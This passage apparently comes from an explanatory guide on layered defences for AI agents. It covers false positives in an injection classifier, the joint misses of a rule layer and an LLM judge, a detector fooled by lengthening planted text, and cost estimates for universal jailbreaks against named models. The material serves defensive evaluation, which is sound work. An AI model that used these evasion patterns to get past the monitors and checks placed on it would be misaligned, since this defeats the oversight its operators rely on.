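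Sometimes one check breaks another outright. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes four defences for an agent's memory, each wrapped around the last. The wrapping cut off one component's access to the stored memories, so it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed. They point out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

When a stack blocks too much, each layer's verdicts can help find the cause. Fokou ran 50 harmless actions through a stack with all its checks switched on, and it blocked 18 (36%). A classifier trained to spot injected text blocked 14 of these because it treated ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks. A language-model judge blocked the other four. In its default setting, the stack sends the actions that the classifier handles badly to the judge instead, and it blocked none of the 50.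 With so few actions, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. The fix was small, but the team could not have found it from the overall block rate alone.

### Attackers who aim at the whole stack

The miss rates in Yang's study are averages over a fixed set of actions, but an attacker doesn't choose actions at random from that set. The rule layer and Claude Opus jointly missed seven of 560 dangerous actions, and an attacker who finds one action like those seven can use it repeatedly.

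Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts, and had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past both checks each time, would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

A perfect score on a fixed set doesn't rule out joint misses either. In one of Yang's three collections, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same action among the 129 they should have blocked, but their true joint miss rate on similar actions could still be nearly 3%. The result puts no limit on the miss rate for actions written specifically to get past both checks, because the set contained none. Yang makes the same point and warns operators not to treat a score near two layers as protection against an attacker who targets the shared misses. An attacker may also find an action that reaches none of the checks.

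Small changes by an attacker can defeat a check that looked strong. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built relied heavily on the length of tool results, which the attacker partly controls. When they made the planted text longer, the detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not test whether an agent would still follow the longer text.

The ranking of the checks can change with the attacker too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model was by far the best safeguard against the first attack program, which succeeded on 3% of requests. A second program, which used a language model to rewrite the request, succeeded on 19% with about a thirtieth of the attempts. A team that tested only against the first program would have trusted the guard far too much.

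In published research, attackers have succeeded against whole pipelines, not just single checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate, although developers had made progress with layered ones.

More recent tests show that a well-built stack can make attacks much more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on attacks against four leading models with all their safeguards in place. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and used it to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber attacks. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

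| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The cost of a successful attack is a more useful measure here than a miss rate, because it accounts for an attacker who keeps trying. The shop could use this cost to set its refund limit. Few people would spend thousands of dollars to steal £100, although a method that works repeatedly would be worth more.

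FAR.AI states that the results for the two strongest models do not guarantee safety, because they cover only the attacks it ran. The figures are also for attackers who make little effort. For some models, experienced jailbreakers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.
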